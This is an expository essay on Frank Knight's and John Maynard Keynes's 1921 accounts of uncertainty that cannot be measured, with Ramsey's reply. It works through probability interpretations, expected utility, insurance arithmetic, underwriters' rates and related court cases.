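# Knight, Keynes and Ramsey on Uncertainty That Cannot Be Measured, and What Followed in Economics

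## What it means to put a number on an uncertainty

In 1921, two economists published books denying that every uncertain event has a numerical probability, meaning a single number from 0 to 1 that obeys the laws of probability. Economists and philosophers have argued over the question ever since. Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reasoned that a firm can treat losses of known probability as one more cost, so profit has to come from uncertainties nobody can measure. John Maynard Keynes came to the subject through logic. His *Treatise on Probability* defined probability as a relation between evidence and a conclusion, and held that only a limited class of these relations have numerical values. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, count the *Treatise* as the earliest formal statement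 of beliefs that numerical probabilities cannot represent.

As a Cambridge undergraduate, Frank Ramsey discussed the *Treatise* with Keynes, and he published a critical review of it in 1922. He wrote his full answer, "Truth and Probability", in 1926. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he left it unpublished, and a friend published it after Ramsey died in 1930 at the age of twenty-six. Ramsey proposed there to measure how strongly a person believes something by how that person would act on it.

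In 1937 Keynes wrote of the distant future, "We simply do not know." In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage set out rules of consistent choice and proved that anyone who follows them acts as if every event had a probability. Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, replied in 1961 by describing bets on coloured balls in which many sensible people make choices that don't fit any assignment of probabilities.

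The question came up again over the risk that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, which has no past cases to count. Some researchers give probabilities for it, while other people and public bodies decline to. Both groups still have to decide what to build, what to forbid and how much to spend on precautions, and an observer may try to infer a probability from those decisions.

### Probabilities, odds and expected utility

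The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave the laws of probability their standard form in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out an elementary version with three laws. No probability is negative. Something certain to happen has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. Each face of a fair die has probability 1/6, so the probability of throwing a 3 or a 6 is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, and the probability of throwing one of the other four numbers is 2/3.

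These laws restrict which probabilities can go together, but they don't determine what the probabilities are. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5 breaks them, because the two must add up to 1. Changing the second number to 0.3 satisfies the laws, whether the forecast is for Bergen or the Sahara. A loaded die with a probability of 1/2 for the six and 1/10 for each of the other faces obeys the same laws as a fair one. Knight, Keynes and Ramsey disagreed about where the starting numbers come from and whether they always exist.

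Gamblers express the same quantity as odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. Odds of *a* to *b* on an event correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Odds of 2 to 1 on mean a probability of 2/3, and 2 to 1 against means 1/3, the same as the chance of the 3 or the 6. The odds on an event equal its probability divided by one minus that probability. A bet is fair when the odds match the probability. For example, someone who stakes £1 at 2 to 1 against on an event with probability 1/3 gains £2 a third of the time and loses £1 two-thirds of the time, which averages out to zero over many bets.

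A bookmaker's odds are usually not fair in this sense. If three horses have true chances of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the bookmaker might offer odds that convert to 60, 50 and 20 per cent. These add up to 130 per cent, and the extra 30 provides the profit. Each number could be a probability on its own, but together they break the laws of probability, and nobody should take them for the bookmaker's beliefs about the race.

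Probabilities enter decisions through expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and summed. "Utility" here is a number for how much a person cares about an outcome. It need not follow money, since a dollar means more to a pauper than to a billionaire. The standard theory of rational choice recommends the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with a walker who would rather not carry an umbrella on a dry day, but would rather have it than not if it rains. Suppose the walker's utilities are these:

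| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

If the probability of rain is 1/3, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of (1/3 × 6) + (2/3 × 8), or about 7.3. Leaving it has an expected utility of (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 10), or about 6.7, so the walker should take it. If the probability is 1/10, the figures are 7.8 for taking it and 9 for leaving it, so the walker should leave it at home.

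The same arithmetic can also be used to infer a probability from a choice. The two acts have equal expected utility when the probability of rain is 1/4. A neighbour who knew the walker's utilities, assumed that the walker maximises expected utility, and saw the walker take the umbrella could infer that the walker's probability of rain was at least 1/4, even if the walker had never thought of a number. Probabilities that an observer infers in this way, or bounds on them like this one, are implicit odds. Much of the later argument is about how much an observer can infer from choices.

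### Three readings of "one-third"

In 1910 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce asked what it means to say that a die has a one-third probability of showing a number divisible by three. He answered that the die has a disposition, rather like a person's habit. Philosophers of physics still discuss that view, but Knight, Keynes and Ramsey disagreed over other interpretations of probability.

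One is that 1/3 is a frequency, meaning that a third of the throws come up 3 or 6. The English logician John Venn held in 1876 that probability is nothing but such a proportion. The great merit of this view is that anyone can check a probability by counting, which is how an insurer estimates the chance that a house will burn down. It works badly for single events. If somebody tosses a coin once and then loses it, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however it was weighted. It is also hard to decide what to count. A man's chance of reaching eighty differs depending on whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or male non-smokers, and counting can't settle which figure is his. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this consequence and wrote that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person.

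On the logical reading, which Keynes held, 1/3 is the degree to which the evidence supports the conclusion that the die will land on 3 or 6. The evidence is that the die has six faces, that two of them show 3 or 6, and that nothing favours one face over another. The degree of support is 1/3 whatever anyone thinks, much as an argument can be valid even if no one accepts it. This reading does not require repeated throws, so it also applies to events that happen only once. After detectives have gathered evidence about a murder, for example, it is natural to think that there is a fact about how strongly it all points to the butler. Keynes thought that the strength of support often could not be expressed as a number, and Ramsey doubted that people could perceive such relations at all.

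Ramsey reads 1/3 as a person's degree of belief. The usual way to define that degree is by a price, an approach whose classic form is due to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Imagine a ticket that pays £1 if the die shows a 3 or a 6 and nothing otherwise. Someone whose degree of belief is 1/3 regards about 33p as the fair price and would be equally willing to buy or sell at it. Another person may price the same ticket differently, and the laws of probability allow both prices as long as each person's prices are consistent with one another. People can price a ticket on an election or a war just as easily.

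But the definition assumes that there is exactly one such price, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there may be none. A person can refuse to trade at all, or the highest price they would pay for the ticket can be well below the lowest price at which they would sell it. This gap may occur when the person's belief is an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities instead of one number.

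With a fair die, the choice of reading hardly matters. Counting throws, weighing the evidence and asking people for their betting prices all give a probability near 1/3, which is probably one reason the readings were so easy to confuse.

### One war, three questions

The claim that an event has no probability can mean that the evidence does not justify a number, that a person does not hold one, or that the person's choices do not imply one. People in the dispute often confused these claims and treated a reply to one as a refutation of another.

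Suppose a merchant in 1937 keeps £10,000 worth of goods in a foreign port. A European war within ten years would destroy them. Moving them somewhere safe would cost £1,000.

Keynes (1937) discussed the same case, the prospect of a European war, in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and found "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Knight had already given a reason that applies here. When a situation is close to unique, nobody can assemble a group of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. The merchant could take all the ten-year periods since 1815 and count how many contained a European war, or he could take only the periods in which the great powers were rearming, or only those with a government like Germany's. The answers would differ, and the last class might have a single member. If Keynes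 meant that history has no bearing on the matter, his claim is stronger than it needs to be. The narrower claim that history doesn't determine a single probability is hard to fault.

The merchant may still have a number in mind. Knight thought that people generally do. He wrote that a person facing a single case expresses an estimate as so many successes in so many trials and "feels" toward it as toward any other probability. Machina and Siniscalchi cite this passage against the common belief that Knight denied people have probabilities in their heads; he denied instead that such estimates have an objective basis. So the merchant might think "one in five" with little basis for it. A more hesitant merchant might have a range instead of a single number, and so pay up to £10 for a ticket worth £100 in the event of war, sell one only for £30 or more, and do nothing at any price in between. A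 third might have no opinion that any price would reveal.

If we ignore interest and assume that the merchant cares only about the average result in money, paying £1,000 to move the goods is worthwhile only if the probability of war is at least 1/10, since 1/10 of £10,000 is £1,000. Choosing to move them therefore implies a probability of at least 1/10, whether the merchant thinks the chance is "one in five" or insists that nobody can know. Keynes came close to granting this in the same article. Although he denied that the evidence could supply a number, he wrote that the need to act compels practical people to behave exactly as they would if they had added up the prospective advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability.

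Inferring a bound on the merchant's probability from the choice also requires knowing the merchant's utilities, which an observer rarely does. A merchant whom the loss would ruin might move the goods at a probability of 1/50, because the last £10,000 matters more than its monetary value. Sometimes the inference fails altogether. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet on the end of the world and stood to win a million pounds. His stake does not show how likely he thought it was, because he could not have spent the winnings.

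A single choice also leaves most probabilities possible, and further choices may narrow the range or may conflict. Suppose the merchant who has just paid to move the goods then sells, for £5, a ticket that pays £100 in the event of war. On the same reckoning in money, the sale implies a probability of at most 1/20. Moving the goods implied at least 1/10, so no single probability fits both choices. If asked, the merchant may still sincerely report one.

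The answers can differ in other ways too. A child who throws a fair die has enough evidence for a probability of 1/3 but doesn't know that such a number exists. Getting from one answer to another takes an extra premise. One is de Finetti's definition: if a degree of belief is the price a person regards as fair, then anyone who has such a price holds a probability, whatever they say they believe. Another is the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational degree of belief in any conclusion, which lets someone infer what a reasonable person would believe from what the evidence supports. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note he wrote in 1929, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of his own theory and took the probabilities as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

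Later economics mostly went the same way. According to *Rationality of Belief*, people count as rational in the modern theory if they satisfy Savage's axioms and behave as if they had a probability for every state of the world.

The test requires only internal consistency, so a person can pass it with probabilities that the evidence doesn't support. In *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2008) argued that economists should study how people form probabilistic beliefs, since in some situations holding them is neither realistic nor necessarily rational.

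## Frank Knight in 1921: the uncertainty that cannot be insured

Knight came to probability through an old puzzle about why profit survives competition. Cornell accepted his thesis on the puzzle in 1916, and he rewrote the whole work before publishing it in 1921. Profit means what a business owner has left after paying for everything that went into the product, including an ordinary wage for the owner's own work and an ordinary return on the owner's own money. If shoes sell for more than these costs, other people will start making shoes, which will bid up the pay of shoemakers and drive down the price of shoes until the gap closes. Economists agreed that competition tends to work this way, yet some firms make profits and others make losses.

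Knight thought that change alone could not explain profit, even if competition takes time to catch up. A manufacturer hires workers and buys materials at agreed prices, and only later sells the product. If everyone could foresee the later price, rival manufacturers would bid up wages and the price of materials until no profit was left. Profit therefore depends on people's ignorance of the future. But ignorance of particular events is not enough, because a firm that can't tell which of its ventures will fail can still plan accurately if it knows what share will.

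### Champagne and fire

To show this, Knight borrowed an example from the German economist Hans von Mangoldt. Some bottles of champagne burst before anyone can sell them. Nobody can predict which ones, but a producer who fills enough bottles loses a practically constant share. Suppose a producer fills 100,000 bottles at a cost of $1 each and 8 per cent burst. The remaining 92,000 must bring in $100,000 to cover the cost, or about $1.09 each. Every competitor has the same breakages and the same cost, so competition pushes the price to about $1.09 and no lower. If 20 per cent burst, the price would be $1.25. Customers pay for the broken bottles just as they pay for the glass and the labour, and the producer makes neither a profit nor a loss from the bursting at either rate.

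Few people own enough buildings to treat fires like this, but insurance solves the problem by grouping many owners. Suppose each building is worth $10,000 and has a 1 in 100 chance of burning down in a year. An owner alone loses nothing in most years and $10,000 in a year with a fire, for an average of $100 a year. If 100 owners share their losses equally, they can expect an average of one fire a year, but about 37 per cent of years have none and about 8 per cent have three or more, which costs each owner at least $300. With 10,000 owners, the average is 100 fires a year. In about 95 per cent of years there are between 80 and 120, so each owner pays between $80 and $120.

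If *n* buildings worth *L* each burn independently with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the cost per owner (the usual measure of how far it strays from its average) is *L*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is about $995 for a single owner and about $10 for 10,000 owners. Sharing the losses therefore turns a large uncertain loss into a small and nearly fixed cost for each owner. Knight added that it makes no difference whether the owners form a mutual society or pay an outside company. If everyone knows the probabilities, competition holds the company's premiums to the losses plus the cost of administration, so the company makes no clear profit.

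This arithmetic works only if the fires are independent, or nearly so, and someone knows *p*. Knight noted that real fires are not entirely independent, because fire spreads. If the true chance of fire might be 1 in 100 or 3 in 100, the company with 10,000 customers might face 100 fires or 300. At a premium of $100 it would collect $1 million and might have to pay out $3 million. Adding customers would reduce the effect of luck by bringing the share who have fires closer to the true chance, but the company still would not know beforehand which chance was the true one, and could set its premium too low.

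### Three kinds of probability

Knight distinguished three situations in which people speak of probability. In the first, such as games of chance, they can calculate it *a priori*, from general principles before any trial. Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw a perfect die a few hundred thousand times to find the chance of a six. In the second, people need statistics, for example to estimate how many buildings will burn, which he thought it would be just as ridiculous to work out from general principles. People in business constantly deal with the second kind of probability and practically never with the first.

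Statistical probability depends on a group of similar cases, and the choice of group can mislead. Knight cited the death rate of American soldiers in the Philippines, which was lower than that of the general population of the United States. The difference is not evidence that the Philippines were healthier, since the general population includes infants and the old. The remedy is to compare like with like, but Knight pointed out that nobody could do this completely. If men were exactly alike and in exactly the same circumstances, they would presumably all die at the same time or all survive, leaving no probability to measure. Insurers therefore work with groups that are similar enough, and use judgment to adjust the rate for a particular building.

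The third kind is the estimate. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering a large investment to increase the capacity of his works. After some figuring that takes account of whatever he can measure, the manufacturer forms an opinion about how the extension will turn out. He can't calculate the probability that this opinion is wrong, as he could calculate a probability for a die. He can't look it up either, because there aren't enough factory extensions with the same product, market and people in charge. Knight wrote that there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances", and he thought most decisions in life are like this.

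Knight sorted these three kinds into two. He called a situation risk when people know how the outcomes are distributed in a group of instances, by calculation or from past statistics, and uncertainty when they don't, as with the factory extension. Gerrard (2024), in *The Road Less Travelled*, compares this with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises's distinction between "class probability" and "case probability".

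### How uncertainty produces profit

Suppose manufacturers in general expect the output of a certain factory to sell for $100,000. They compete for the workers, materials and premises it needs, and so bid the total cost up to about that figure. One manufacturer expects the output to sell for $120,000, but has to pay only the market rate. He makes $20,000 if he is right, but loses $15,000 if the output sells for $85,000, because he has promised the workers and suppliers fixed amounts. If his rivals had shared his forecast, they would have offered up to $120,000, and the gain would have gone to the workers and suppliers. Knight therefore described profit as a residue, and as a "margin of error in calculation" by the people who failed to bid as much as the services were worth.

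Runde (2021), in *Probability, risk and uncertainty*, gives the usual summary of Knight's theory, that profit is the reward entrepreneurs receive for bearing uncertainties they can't insure. "Reward" may suggest that bearing uncertainty pays on average, which Knight didn't claim. He argued that where people have little ability and great courage, they bid wages and prices so high that entrepreneurs as a class lose money, and that profits are large when people are timid. Whether total profit is positive depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate their prospects, which the theory doesn't determine.

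A manufacturer can't buy insurance against a bad forecast, partly because the insurer has no group of similar cases from which to set a premium. Another reason is moral hazard. A manufacturer with full cover has less reason to judge carefully, and the insurer can't easily check, since much of the judging happens in the manufacturer's head. A firm can pool some of the uncertainty itself. If one owner makes many decisions, good guesses are more likely to offset bad ones, and Knight thought this must be an important cause of the growth of large firms. Investors also pool uncertainty by spreading their money over many companies. If firms and investors could do enough of this, the uncertainty would disappear, and so would profit. Knight therefore gave two alternative conditions for true profit: either nobody can tell how good the entrepreneurs' judgment is, or no organisation exists that could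 combine enough of their judgments.

### What the short accounts leave out

Econlib's *Frank Hyneman Knight* describes uncertainty as an event "whose probability cannot be known". Several passages in Knight's 1921 book will surprise readers who know only this description.

Knight wrote that when someone deals with a single case in isolation, there is "no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty. Suppose two investors are each considering one venture. One has good statistics showing that 70 per cent of such ventures succeed, and the other merely feels that the chance is about 70 per cent. Knight would expect them to choose alike. The difference appears when they take on a hundred ventures. The investor with statistics can count on about seventy successes, but the other has no such assurance, since the 70 per cent may be badly wrong. Knight's theory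 of profit depends on this difference across many ventures.

But he added that if the odds really are known, it doesn't matter that a case is unique. A gambler who plays a hundred different games once each can rely on the laws of probability as much as one who plays the same game a hundred times. Knight thought hardly any intelligent person would treat a case with known odds as wholly isolated unless a whole fortune or a life was at stake.

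Knight imagined two men about to draw from an urn of red and black balls. One knows that there are three red balls to every black one, while the other knows only that there are balls of both colours. If the second man has to bet, Knight wrote, he will have to act as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg later used a similar urn to show that many people do not bet this way. Knight's reasoning also has a small gap, because the second man has no reason to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but he could refuse both at even money.

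Knight did not think that this man knew the probability. He rejected the principle of indifference, the doctrine that alternatives are equally probable merely because we have no reason to favour one over another. He argued that we know there is no reason for a fair coin to fall one way rather than the other, whereas the man at the urn is simply ignorant. Knight also described someone who may look into the urn but not count the balls. That person has an estimate, which is better than ignorance but less accurate than a count.

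Knight distinguished three kinds of probability, but he said that two of them, statistical probability and estimates, differ only in degree. No two houses are exactly alike, and probably no decision is so unusual that it can't be compared with others. One could count how many factory extensions had succeeded, but Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the result. He was sure that a manufacturer would give far more weight to his opinion of his own judgment. The manufacturer may be wrong to do so, and Knight himself remarked that ordinary people have little sense of what their opinions are worth.

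Knight thought that people facing uncertainty form an estimate and also judge how good that estimate is. He disagreed with the American economist Irving Fisher, who recognised only one estimate, the feeling of probability itself. Knight thought that action depends as much on confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is. If two manufacturers both put the chance of success at 80 per cent, one after years in the trade and the other after an afternoon's reading, only the first might go ahead.

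Knight wrote that the uncertainty a person feels is a product of two probabilities. If the manufacturer gives the extension an 80 per cent chance of success and thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that this estimate is sound, the product is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. But this leaves out the cases in which the estimate is wrong and the extension succeeds anyway. If it succeeded in half of those cases, the total would be 0.6 + (0.25 × 0.5), or 0.725. With that correction the two judgments reduce to a single probability, which is roughly what Fisher had maintained. To keep them separate, one has to hold that confidence affects the choice in some way the final number doesn't capture. Knight's remarks about conduct suggest this view, though he gave no rule for how confidence affects the choice.

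Finally, Knight saw that one could find a group of similar cases where there seemed to be none by collecting the same man's decisions in all sorts of situations, rather than other factory extensions. If he has been right 70 times in 100, there is some basis for putting the chance that he is right this time at 70 per cent. Knight thought that an astounding number of decisions rest on rough estimates of this kind, including whom to hire and how much to pay. Modern researchers use the same idea when they build formal track records of forecasters. Knight also recognised that a few successes prove little, since even a poor golfer will sometimes sink a twenty-foot putt. He added that a business career is short, which limits the number of decisions to count, and that a man who makes more decisions may make them less well.

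### The quarrel over his meaning

For a long time economists took more from Knight's account of how competition would work *without* uncertainty than from his account of uncertainty. Bhide, in *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, reports that George Stigler, Knight's student and later a Nobel laureate, considered the work on competition enormously influential but found that the work on uncertainty lacked "substantive structure". Perhaps that is why scholars were still arguing about Knight's definition of uncertainty a century later.

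Knight is most commonly interpreted as saying that there are no probabilities under uncertainty. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, trace this interpretation to earlier economists, with Milton Friedman's 1976 version probably the standard one. They point out that it made the concept easy to dismiss. If a probability is just a person's degree of belief, people can have one about anything, and nothing remains for "uncertainty" to describe. But as Machina and Siniscalchi objected, Knight never denied that people hold such probabilities. In chapter VII, he wrote that it could "hardly be overemphasized" that businessmen judge probabilities in these cases, and at the start of chapter VIII he offered "objective" and "subjective" probability as alternative names for risk and uncertainty.

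LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, went to the other extreme. They argued that Knight, like modern economists, assumed people always act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse because of moral hazard or adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy. Chapter VIII contains some good evidence for this reading. Knight noted there that underwriters at Lloyd's of London insured against a royal coronation not taking place on schedule, and insured the weather in places with no weather records. If the underwriters were competent and cautious, their premiums covered their losses even on the most unusual contingencies. He concluded that uniqueness alone doesn't prevent insurance, and that moral hazard is a large part of what does. Barzel (1987), in *Knight's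 'Moral Hazard' Theory of Organization*, likewise found in the book a largely overlooked explanation of the firm based on moral hazard.

Still, the same chapter counts against defining uncertainty as uninsurability. Knight called the typical business risk uninsurable because it is unmeasurable, and unmeasurable because nobody can classify it, so the failure of insurance is a consequence. Uninsurable and unmeasurable risks also do not fully overlap. Lloyd's insured things that nobody could measure, and *The Geneva Risk and Insurance Review 2010* (2010) quotes Knight's remark that practical difficulties may prevent insurance "even where the risk is determinate". "Always" is too strong as well. Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, points to Knight's discussion of people who buy long-shot gambles at bad odds and refuse small risks at good ones. Rakow compares it with prospect theory,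 a later psychological theory in which people overweight small probabilities. Knight set such behaviour aside to simplify his economics, but he didn't think it was rare.

Langlois and Cosgel argued that under Knight's uncertainty people do not even know the list of possible outcomes, so the problem arises before anyone assigns a probability. In the standard economic model of the used-car market, by contrast, buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, but everyone agrees that there are these two sorts. The idea is attractive, and entrepreneurs certainly meet such situations, but as a reading of Knight's text it stretches the word "instances". In chapter VII, Knight used it for the things people group together, such as throws of a die or buildings exposed to fire. The manufacturer knows that the extension may or may not pay, but he lacks a set of similar extensions. Knight did mention events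 so revolutionary that nobody expected them, but he added them "for completeness" to a list of other sources of uncertainty, which suggests that he did not consider them central.

Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, examined Knight's thesis, his student notes and his supervisor's comments on the drafts as well as the book. They conclude that his uncertainty combines partial knowledge and subjective belief with "real indeterminism", the view that the future is not yet fixed. Knight held that view, or at least leaned strongly towards it. But indeterminism can't be what separates uncertainty from risk, because his best example of real indeterminateness is a game of chance, where the probabilities are known exactly. He also wrote that any lack of order in the universe could be ignored in practice, since people know far less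 than can be known.

Knight's thesis already used "uncertainty" in two senses. In a passage from 1916 that Townsend and colleagues quote, he said that uncertainty about a judgment might mean the confidence a person feels in it or how dependable it really is, and then called these two aspects of the same thing. The book keeps both meanings. Knight began chapter VIII by defining uncertainty as the lack of a known distribution, but some pages later he measured the uncertainty that affects conduct by how confident the person feels. The two can vary separately. A roulette player who bets on red knows the odds exactly but feels very unsure of winning, while a founder with an untried product does not know the odds but may feel no doubt at all. Feelings of confidence explain who decides to go into business, but Knight needed the missing distribution to explain how profit survives competition. Much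 of the disagreement among his readers comes from treating one of these meanings as the only one.

Runde (1998), in *Clarifying Frank Knight's Discussion of the Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, charged Knight with "an elementary confusion". His argument, summarised in the blog post *Risk versus Uncertainty in Frank Knight’s Thought* (2014), is that Knight placed his three kinds of probability on a single scale, with statistical probability in the middle, according to how alike the grouped cases are. Yet Knight also said that *a priori* and statistical probability rest on fundamentally different kinds of knowledge, the first calculated in advance, as for a die, and the second gathered from experience, as in a fire record. Both statements are in chapter VII, and they do conflict, because sorting houses into ever finer groups will never turn a fire record into a calculation from equally likely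 cases. But the conflict affects only the part of the scale between the die and the fire record. Knight's theory of profit depends on the part between the fire record and the factory extension, where the cases do differ only in how much they resemble one another.

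## Keynes's Treatise on Probability: probabilities without numbers

Knight thought that some probabilities could not be measured because there were too few similar cases. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, gave a more general explanation based on logic, which applies even when past cases are plentiful, as with tomorrow's rain. The book began as a dissertation for a Cambridge fellowship. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1922), reviewing it, recalled going over the proofs with Keynes and Bertrand Russell in the summer of 1914, until Keynes left to advise the authorities in London on the foreign exchanges. The war then delayed the book for seven years.

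### Probability as a relation

Many good arguments give some reason to believe their conclusions without guaranteeing them. Darwin's evidence, for example, supports natural selection but doesn't prove it. Keynes thought that people who call the theory probable are claiming a real connection between the evidence and the theory, rather than just expressing an inclination to agree with Darwin. He called this connection a probability. If knowing the evidence *h* justifies a degree of belief *α* in the conclusion *a*, he wrote *a*/*h* = *α*, where the stroke means "given" rather than division. On this view, now called logical probability, any two people with the same evidence should believe the conclusion to the same degree.

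Keynes thought that asking for a probability without saying on what evidence made no more sense than asking how far away a town is without saying from where. Broad gave the example of a man who has swallowed arsenic. If we know nothing else about him, he will very probably be dead in half an hour. If we then learn that he has taken an emetic, his death becomes much less probable. The first probability is still correct, because death is very likely given only that he swallowed arsenic.

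Keynes did not define this relation in simpler terms and doubted that anyone could. In his view, people have to perceive it directly, as they perceive that a conclusion follows from its premises. He accepted that some people perceive these relations better than others, and that there may be some that no one can perceive.

### Does every probability have a number?

Most earlier writers thought that every probability could be expressed as a number. W. F. Donkin argued in 1851 that a number can represent any definite state of belief, even if the number is hard to find. He compared it to the total energy of the moving particles in a human body, which nobody could calculate but which surely has some value. Augustus De Morgan held that if one thing can be greater than another, we must also be able to conceive of it as twice or three times as great. Keynes replied that being able to rank things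 does not guarantee that we can measure them. A picture may look more like one painter's work than another's, but saying that the resemblance is twice as great seldom means anything.

Keynes believed that a few probabilities have numbers, that we can only rank many others, and that some pairs have no order at all. He had little patience with the idea that a probability could have a number nobody knows. The chance that a walker caught in a thunderstorm gets home alive illustrates the possibilities. It might have a number we can find, or one nobody knows. We might be able to rank it above or below some other chances without measuring it, and there might be others we can't compare it with at all.

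People say they don't know the probability of dying in a railway accident until someone shows them the statistics. Keynes thought this confused two bodies of evidence. The statistics would give the traveller a new probability, relative to the new evidence, rather than reveal a number already contained in what the traveller knew before. In his view, a probability is properly unknown only to someone who has the evidence but lacks the skill to see what it supports.

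Keynes made probability relative to human powers of reasoning, so a relation that no human could perceive doesn't count, even if a perfect reasoner could find an exact number in the traveller's present evidence. An opponent can reject that stipulation. Keynes's better argument is that nobody had proposed a method for calculating such numbers, not even an impractical one. Nobody can say what units to add up for the traveller in the storm, whereas physicists can say what it would mean to add up the energy of the particles in a body.

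Some evidence may also give a conclusion no probability of any kind. Bertrand Russell (1922), reviewing *A Treatise on Probability* for the *Mathematical Gazette*, noticed that Keynes had not said definitely whether every pair of propositions has a probability-relation. Russell guessed that Keynes would see none between "2 + 2 = 4" and "Napoleon disliked poodles". Where the evidence does bear on the conclusion, Keynes preferred to say that there is a probability without a number, and admitted that this was partly a choice of words.

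### The underwriters and the beauty contest

Underwriters can set premiums without measuring probabilities, so the willingness of Lloyd's to insure practically anything does not refute Keynes. He looked up their rates for the American presidential election of 1912. On 23 August they were asking £60 for a policy that paid £100 if Woodrow Wilson won, £30 for one on Taft and £20 for one on Roosevelt. Like a bookmaker's odds, these rates add up to more than 100 per cent. They total 110, so a broker who sold one of each policy made £10 whichever of the three won and needed no opinion about the election. If customers rushed to insure against one candidate, the broker would raise that rate to protect his profit, even though the evidence about the election had not changed.

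Dividing each premium by 110 to remove the profit gives about 55, 27 and 18 per cent. These figures add up to 100, as probabilities should, but that does not show that they are probabilities, since other customers would have produced other figures. Keynes also doubted that two equally intelligent brokers with the same evidence would always quote the same rate. When the ship *Waratah* disappeared in South African waters, the rate for reinsuring it rose as time passed and fell when ships went out to search. It rose again when someone found nameless wreckage, and fell when people remembered a ship that had drifted safely for two months in similar circumstances. Each movement had a reason, but Keynes saw no reason for quoting exactly 75, 83 or 78 per cent.

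Keynes did concede that underwriters' rates show many probabilities to be greater or less than some number. Even this is too generous for a broker with a balanced book, who could think that Taft had a 40 per cent chance and still sell the policy at 30, because he profits whatever happens. The inference works better for a policy sold on its own. An underwriter who cares only about average results and accepts £60 for £100 of cover is acting as if the chance of paying is at most 60 per cent. We learn from this about the underwriter's choices, and perhaps his beliefs, whereas Keynes was asking what the evidence supports. Keynes's reply succeeds on that question, but it does not show that the underwriter has no exact degree of belief.

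The courts had met the same difficulty in a 1911 case. The *Daily Express* had run a beauty contest that attracted 6,000 photographs. The fifty women with the most votes from readers were to meet Seymour Hicks, who would choose twelve prizewinners. One woman, who had come top in her district, did not get a fair opportunity to attend and sued for the loss of her chance of a prize. The defence said that nobody could calculate the chance because it depended on Hicks's taste. One of the appeal judges answered that, with twelve prizes among fifty competitors, the average chance was about one in four, and the jury could work from that.

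Keynes thought the result fair but denied that one in four was her probability on the full evidence. She had won her district, which made her chance better than that of competitors who had not, but nobody could say by how much. The court got its number by ignoring this fact and Hicks's preferences. The jury awarded £100, which at a chance of 12 in 50 would make each prize worth about £417, and Keynes remarked that they could not have been worth so much. In another case, a breeder claimed 700 guineas because the owner of a stallion had sold it before it could serve his mare. His profit would have depended on the health of the stallion, mare and foal, among other things. The judge found the chances too uncertain to value and awarded a shilling.

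### Black clouds and a high barometer

A person can often tell whether a new fact raises or lowers a probability but not by how much. A third experiment makes a generalisation more trustworthy than two did, but Keynes knew of no principle for measuring the increase. New information can even make a probability harder to calculate precisely. The historian Edward Gibbon calculated his chances of survival from mortality tables. Keynes wrote that if Gibbon had then called a doctor, his chances would have turned out better or worse than the tables implied, and he could no longer have calculated them so precisely.

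Robert (2010), in *Reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability*, calls this an "ultra-conditioning fallacy". Any two people differ if we know enough about them, so the same reasoning would stop statisticians from generalising about people at all. It would be a fallacy to conclude that mortality tables are useless, because an insurer who knows only Gibbon's age can still use them. But Keynes's point was narrower and concerned Gibbon himself, who has evidence the tables leave out.

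In some cases we can't even rank the probabilities. Suppose we are setting out for a walk, and the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Is rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not? Keynes was prepared to argue that sometimes none of these is true, and that it is then rational to decide about the umbrella by caprice and "waste no time on the debate". This is different from saying that the two signs balance. If they did, a slightly darker cloud would make rain more likely than not, but in Keynes's case it may leave the walker just as unsure as before. A critic could still say that the walker is bad at weighing evidence, and the example alone can't rule that out.

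Keynes therefore offered an account of what "more probable" means. One probability is greater than another when it lies between the other and certainty on the same path, and there is more than one path from impossibility to certainty. Here is a sketch of two such paths for rain, where each arrow leads to a higher probability:

- impossible → rain, given the season → rain, given the season and black clouds → certain
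- impossible → rain, given the season → rain, given the season and a falling barometer → certain

In the sketch, 0 stands for impossibility and 1 for certainty, and every probability lies at one of these ends or between them. Black clouds make rain more likely than the season alone does, and so does a falling barometer. But no arrow connects the clouds and the barometer, so neither probability need be greater, nor need they be equal. Mathematicians call this a partial order. In Keynes's own diagram, the numerical probabilities all lie on one path. Other paths may cross it, so a probability without a number can still be less than one with a number.

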